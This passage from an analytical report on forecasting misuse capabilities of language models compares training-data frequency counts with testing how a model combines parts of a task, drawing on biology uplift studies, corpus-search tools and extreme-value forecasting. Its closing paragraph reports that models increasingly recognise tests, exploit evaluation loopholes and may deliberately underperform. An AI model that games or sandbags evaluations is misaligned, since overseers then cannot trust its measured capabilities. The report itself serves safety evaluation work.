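Both models presumably knew a great deal about training language models, including the ideas that SDPO builds on. A forecaster who checked only whether they knew those ideas would have overestimated what they could do. A forecast based on training-data frequency would have been more accurate, because it would have predicted failure.

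It also gets some support from newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the study with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, and it searched the provided code for the method's name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. But GPT-6 Astra is also stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having seen the paper from that of greater capability.

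Access to the method was not enough either. Claude Fable 5.1, another newer model, tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments. None of the models matched the published result, including Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper, as in the open-book tests of the filtering studies. This suggests that carrying out a long experiment was a separate obstacle, which neither a count of documents nor a list of known concepts would have revealed.

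The models' failures fit the earlier point about checkers. When they could not make progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by luck more likely. If someone runs a useless method ten times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's mean score. A Lean checker would reject a wrong proof every time it was submitted. Machine learning experiments also require far more resources per attempt than checking a proof.

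The test covers a single method, so it is weak evidence about research in general. The company Prime Intellect found something similar when it gave agents an AI research task without internet access. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients of the best solutions all resembled ones in the literature. This is compatible with the composition view, since the topology proof also had familiar ingredients. Epoch AI observed a failure to arrange such ingredients into something that works, which does count against the view.

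The theorem and the training method also came from different models. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the disproof in December, while Epoch AI's main test used public models that were already several months old. The two results may differ partly because models improved in between.

### Written knowledge of biology

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and reported a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The baseline for human experts is 21.6%. The model's score excludes questions the model refused to answer, and the tested version had some safeguards switched off, so the score measures what the model knows rather than what the public can get from it.

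The model did about equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts, so its score is less likely to come from tricks like choosing the longest answer, which O'Brien and colleagues found very effective on WMDP. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test but lower on two others, one of which covers highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological capability.

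These scores favour neither view, because a model could reach 61% by recalling thousands of papers or by reasoning from general biology. Someone with access to the training data could sort the questions by the number of documents that support each answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia. High accuracy on questions with almost no supporting documents would be evidence for composition.

Another SecureBio test is better evidence of how well a model can combine knowledge it is given. The model had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers describing them. A version without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. This open-book task is much longer than answering a question about one abstract, and the result suggests that missing facts are a weak barrier once someone supplies the right papers. The tools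 were already public, though, so the model may have seen some of their code in training.

Models also help novices answer biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models answered over 17% of computer-based biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, which seems to be an odds ratio, since the percentages differ by a factor of about 3.4. On the virology test, the averages were 27.7% with a model and 5.1% without. The internet group could also look up facts, so the models evidently provided more than access to published information. They may have found information faster, explained it better or combined it for the user.

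### Skill in the laboratory

Choosing what to do next in a laboratory falls between written knowledge and manual skill. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records that were unlikely to be on the open internet. They gave each model the records up to the point of decision and graded its proposed next step against what the laboratory had decided. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria.

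The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. This resembles the failure of the small models that knew two facts but could not combine them. The score may understate how well the models make ordinary laboratory decisions, because the researchers reworked any task that a model passed trivially and because a laboratory's own choice is not always the only sensible one.

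Actually doing the work is harder to study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

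Models may have helped people with one task, growing cells. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers included everyone, and they found no significant difference on the other tasks.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice rather than reading. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which also caused part of the failure. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is a poor guide to how much current models would help.

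Even with better advice, novices would still have trouble carrying out the steps. Suppose a project has five steps, the advice for each is right 80% of the time, and a novice with correct advice carries out each step successfully 60% of the time. The novice will finish the project about 2.5% of the time. If the advice becomes 99% accurate, this rises to about 7.4%, so success almost triples but most novices still fail. In a trial with 77 people in each group, we would expect about two successes with the less accurate advice and six with the more accurate advice, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

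Neither view provides the 60% in that calculation, so forecasting physical harm requires separate evidence about the people who would act on the model's advice.

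## What each view asks of an evaluator

An evaluator who trusts the frequency view starts with access to the training data and can make a forecast before the model exists. One who trusts the composition view starts by listing the abilities that a harmful task requires, and needs access to a model to test for them. The two approaches also tend to fail in different ways.

### Counting the hazardous content

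On the frequency view, the evaluator lists the words that hazardous content would contain, including aliases, abbreviations and translations, and searches the training data for them. The evaluator then reads a sample of the matches, since many may be useless, as Kandpal and colleagues found with trivia. If too much hazardous content remains, the developer filters it out and the evaluator counts again.

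To turn the count into a forecast, the evaluator needs to know how recall varies with frequency. They can pick harmless facts of a similar kind, such as obscure medical ones, count how often each appears in the training data, measure how often an existing model recalls them, and fit a curve. The existing model should be about the same size as the new one, because larger models learn rarer facts. Once the new model is ready, the evaluator can check the forecast with closed-book tests.

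Several free tools can do the counting on open collections of text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a platform that counts and searches terabytes of documents. *Infini-gram* (2024) offers a website for searching four popular collections, including the Pile and C4. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of search to 46 terabytes, including three early-2025 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Counting a short phrase takes less than half a second. Xu, Liu and colleagues estimate that 1,500 machines could index the whole archive, about a petabyte, in 19 hours.

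An evaluator can use the same tools to check the closed-book test itself for contamination. Xu and colleagues cut test questions into overlapping strings of 50 characters and looked for each string in the text collections. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its strings appeared there. Up to 40% of the questions in SQuAD, a widely used reading test, were contaminated. Across all the tests, most of the contaminated questions appeared with the right answer. An evaluator who used such questions might mistake a model's memory of the test for knowledge of the subject.

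All of these tools look for exact wording, so small edits can make them miss a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that an exact-match tool could no longer trace code to its source after someone renamed the variables. The tool worked on very short snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but did much worse than a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

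*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tolerates replaced, added and missing words and takes under 0.3 seconds on 1.4 trillion tokens. It found copies of test questions that exact search had missed, but it also returns false matches. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62 on its similarity scale, where identical phrases score 1. The evaluator has to choose a cutoff, and the number of matches may change a lot depending on that choice.

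An evaluator can also start from what the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a response from an open OLMo model and finds the passages that appear word for word in the model's training data, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model. When the model solved a competition mathematics problem, a line of its calculation appeared in the data from the later stages of training. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The lack of a match also doesn't show that the model composed something new, since it may have learned the same content in other words.

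### When the training data is secret

Outsiders can rarely search a frontier model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects they were least open about. The 2025 edition added companies and changed some criteria, so the fall may overstate how much any one company's practices worsened.

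They can use a public collection as a stand-in or try to infer the data from the model.

Some evidence about a model's training data is in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging the most common pairs of symbols first, so the order of the merges reveals something about the text it processed. From that order, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's was computer code. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) uses the vocabulary to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training data was polluted, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the answer. These estimates are far too coarse to show how often a single hazardous topic appears, and a developer may build the tokenizer from different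 text than it uses to train the model.

Outsiders can do somewhat better when a model's weights are open. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that a model represents a relation, such as the one between a singer and a band, in a simpler form when the two names often appear together in training. They then used measurements of the model's internal activity to estimate how often a term had appeared. They calibrated the method on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J without using GPT-J's training data. The estimates for single terms were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average.

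Individual estimates could still be far off. "Princess Diana" appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training data. The method estimated 5,826 when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's. The method also did barely better than guessing the average when it estimated how often two terms appeared together, which is the number a forecaster most needs on the frequency view.

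For closed models, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes giving the model the start of a document, collecting many continuations and checking how closely they match the rest of the document. Close matches suggest that the document was in the training data. The method requires access only to the model's output, but the evaluator must already have the document, and the result doesn't show how much text on its subject was in the training data.

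European Union law gives outsiders a little more information. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the EU's AI Office began enforcing this in August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary lists large public datasets and describes what the developer collected from the web, mainly so that copyright holders can check on their work. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers need to describe some private datasets only in general terms. The summary shows which sources a developer used, but not how often a hazardous concept appears in them.

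Regulators can ask developers for information that isn't public. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In principle, a regulator could use such a request to ask for training-data counts.

### Testing the parts and the joins

On the composition view, the evaluator asks people who understand the harmful task to break it into parts. The evaluator notes which parts a user could do alone or look up, since the model doesn't have to provide those, and then tests the model on each part separately, using harmless content and several kinds of prompt.

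The evaluator next tests the model on harmless combinations of the same depth, meaning that they have the same number of parts and that as many of those parts depend on an earlier result. For example, if the harmful task involves reading a technical drawing, adapting a procedure to different equipment and scheduling the work, a harmless task with much the same structure is moving a bakery's production to a smaller oven.

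Comparing the success rate S on these combinations with the product of the separate rates gives a joining factor:

c = S / (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ).

If c is 1, combining the parts adds no failures. For three combined skills, c was about 0.42 (0.37 / 0.88) for Zhao and colleagues' best fine-tuned Llama 2 model. For three combined functions, c was close to zero for the model that Yuan and colleagues trained only on single functions. c varies too much between models and tasks for an evaluator to use a value from a published study. Measuring it well takes many tests. With 100 harmless tasks, an observed success rate of 24% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

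Where the law forbids a direct test, as it does for abuse images without special permission, the evaluator can test only harmless combinations. Otherwise, they can go on to test the harmful task itself or a close proxy.

Evaluators should also repeat the combined tests under the conditions users will have, with relevant documents in the prompt and a model that can search, run programs, and retry when it notices a failed step. If the model has open weights, they should also fine-tune it on harmless combinations, because users can do the same. Several models used together may also be able to do more than any one of them alone, so testing each one separately can understate the risk, as *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues.

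All of this takes much more expert time than a text search, and the developer still has no forecast when choosing the training data. The developer could test an earlier model instead, or estimate the parts from their separate frequencies, as Wiedemer and colleagues did with the geometric mean.

### A worked forecast

In a hypothetical example, a harmful task has three parts, and the model succeeds at them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The parts never appeared together in the training data.

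| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency view | Co-occurrence frequency of zero | Near 0 |
| Composition view | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Filtering halves success on the weakest part | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The prompt supplies the weakest part | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Ten independent tries at 0.24 | 1 − 0.76¹⁰ | 0.94 |

The weakest part affects the forecast most. If the model became perfect at one of the strong parts, the forecast would rise only from 0.24 to 0.27. Giving the model a document that supplies the weak part more than triples the forecast, even though the model still gets that part wrong one time in twenty, perhaps because it misreads the document.

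Halving success on the weakest part, from 0.30 to 0.15, means removing about 82% of the relevant text. This uses the invented slope from earlier, 20 percentage points for each tenfold change in frequency. A user can then make up for the filter by trying more times. At a 0.12 probability of success per try, the probability of at least one success is 0.72 in ten tries and 0.92 in twenty, nearly the same as in ten tries without the filter.

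The bottom row assumes that the user can recognise a success. Otherwise ten tries add nothing, because picking one at random still gives 0.24.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The product assumes that success on one part is independent of success on the others, but dependence can't change the answer very much in this example. The model can't complete the whole task more often than it completes the weakest part, so its chance of success is at most 0.30. If no two parts ever fail on the same attempt, the failures take up 10%, 10% and 70% of attempts, which leaves a chance of 0.10. The true value is therefore between 0.10 and 0.30, as long as joining the parts adds no failures.

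The range is much wider when the parts are about equally difficult. If a model has a 0.6 chance of succeeding at each of three parts, the product is 0.22, but its true chance of succeeding at all three could be anything from 0 to 0.6. An evaluator can narrow this range by testing all the parts on the same cases and checking whether the model tends to fail them together.

Failures in joining can lower the forecast more. A joining factor of 0.42 cuts it from 0.24 to 0.10, and a factor near zero cuts it to almost zero, which matches the frequency view's forecast. The harmless combinations are therefore the most informative tests in the programme, because without them an evaluator who knows that the model has learned every part still can't tell whether the forecast should be closer to 0.24 or to 0.

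Repeated tries are often not independent either. A success rate of 0.24 could mean that every request works about a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of requests always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed request is useless. Friedrich and colleagues' image generator was in between. About 16% of its pictures were unsafe, so if each try had been independent, 94% of the prompts should have produced an unsafe picture within 16 tries, but only 43% did.

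### From a few hundred requests to many thousands

An evaluator therefore needs to know how success varies between requests, which small tests don't show well. If a model fails all 100 independent requests in a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%, which could still mean thousands of successes in a million requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to learn more from a small test. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that request with the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether the request worked. Two requests that both fail nearly every time may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million, and the first is much better evidence of what a larger set of requests would contain.

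The forecast depends on the highest probabilities, because the most effective requests create much of the risk. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives the probability that the best request in a much larger set would have. The idea comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

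Suppose the best of 100 requests succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 requests succeeds once in 100. The probability rises from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², so the exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The best of 10,000 would then succeed about 5% of the time (10⁻¹·³³), and the best of 100,000 about 13%. An evaluator who had never seen a request succeed more than 1% of the time could therefore predict that a larger set would contain a more dangerous one.

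Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models and their pretrained-only versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the score of the best request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the misuse forecasts that went from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

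A factor of ten is a generous standard, and some forecasts missed it by a lot. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), though mostly for probabilities so small that the absolute error was under two percentage points. Most experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that looked for useful content anywhere in the answer, 75% of the method's predictions about whether any request would work more than half the time were correct.

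The method assumes that later requests resemble those in the test. Real attackers learn from failed attempts and may find a kind of request that the evaluator never sampled. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, because generating millions of requests would have cost too much.

Their method requires neither the training data nor a list of parts, so an evaluator can use it without choosing between the two views. But it requires a finished model, and it can't predict what happens if a user supplies a missing document or fine-tunes the model, since either would change all the probabilities. It could work well alongside the composition programme. An evaluator could apply it to harmless combinations and learn how much a large number of users would add, without asking for anything dangerous.

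### Predicting scores from smaller models

To forecast a model's capabilities before training it, a developer has to extrapolate from smaller models, but scores on particular tasks are hard to predict this way. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace much of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests turn a model's probabilities into a score (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*).

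A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a question. The probability of the correct answer grows quite predictably as developers use more computing power for training. On a set of difficult school science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. A multiple-choice test counts only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the share further.

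This is because the score now also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and three wrong options 0.2 each, it picks the correct one. If a single wrong option has 0.6, it picks that instead. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when a model gave the correct option the same probability on different questions, the probability of the wrong options could vary by many orders of magnitude. They point out that these differences don't cancel out over a large test, because shifting probability between wrong options changes the score only when one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer.

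The study covered five families of fairly small models and used only multiple-choice tests, so this may not be the main obstacle on long tasks. Still, it affects both views. Even if an evaluator could perfectly predict the probability of a correct answer from its frequency in the training data, the test score could surprise them. They would do better to track that probability from model to model and treat the score as a rougher measure.

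Multiple-choice tests can also make the product formula's forecast too high, because lucky guesses inflate the rate for every part. If the rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in the worked forecast came from questions with four options and the model guessed at random when it didn't know, its real rates would be about 0.87, 0.87 and 0.07. Their product is 0.05, so the forecast of 0.24 would be nearly five times too high. Tests in which the model writes its own answer avoid this problem.

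### False reassurance and false alarm

Each view can mislead an evaluator in both directions.

| | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency view | The data contains no example, but the model assembles one | The data contains many examples, but the model hasn't learned from them |
| Composition view | The evaluator overlooks retries, tools or help from the user | The model knows the parts but cannot join them |

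When a forecast based on training-data frequency is wrong, it usually underestimates what the model can do, as with AISI's hardest test network. It can also overestimate the model's capabilities. For example, Gu and colleagues' small model failed to learn invented biographies that appeared many times in its training data.

The composition view leads more often to false alarms, especially when the evaluator tests only the parts. Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method is an example. On long tasks, it can also lead to false reassurance if the evaluator ignores retries.

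False reassurance and false alarms rarely do equal harm. A developer who is falsely reassured may release a model without the safeguards it needs, and cannot take it back if the weights are open. A false alarm may delay a useful model, keep it from researchers, or lead the developer to filter harmless material from the training data, which makes the model somewhat worse.

A simple rule shows how the costs affect the decision. Let p be the chance that the model can provide the harmful output to someone who tries to get it, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

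p · L > C, or p > C / L.

If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold is 0.01. The composition forecast of 0.24 is well above it, and so is the 0.10 that remains after allowing for failures in joining. The joining factor would have to be below about 0.04 to change the decision. The frequency forecast is almost zero, which is below the threshold, so using it would change the decision. When the possible harm is severe, a rough composition forecast is therefore usually good enough, and the worst mistake is to put the chance at zero when it isn't. If the loss is only five times the cost, as it might be for offensive text, the threshold is 0.2. This lies between 0.10 and 0.24, so the evaluator needs to measure the joining factor carefully.

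With a low threshold, the composition view can make almost anything look dangerous. Thirty common concepts form 4,060 different triples, and a capable model will have learned all thirty. Nobody can test every triple, and safeguards against all of them would make the model useless. Evaluators have to start from credible routes to harm and work back to the abilities each route requires. This takes knowledge of biology, computer security or crime that neither a corpus nor a model test provides.

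### What developers rely on now

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, names model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments as practical approaches. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if a model reaches a given threshold. All of these depend mainly on testing models.

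Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That response is closer to the composition view, because the companies acted on what a model might enable someone to do, whether or not its training data contained a complete answer.

It is unclear whether any of the 12 frameworks uses counts of hazardous content to forecast a capability. The EU's code of practice calls for reviews of training data, but to check for poisoning and tampering. Some developers find and filter out hazardous content, but they could do that without using the amount to forecast a capability. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, recommends searching training data partly because it can help predict how a model will behave.

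Training-data counts could become more useful as tests become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release. A model that detects a test can underperform on it, but it can't change how often a concept appeared in its training data. It may also be less likely to detect a test of a dangerous capability's harmless parts, though it could underperform there too if it detects the evaluation.
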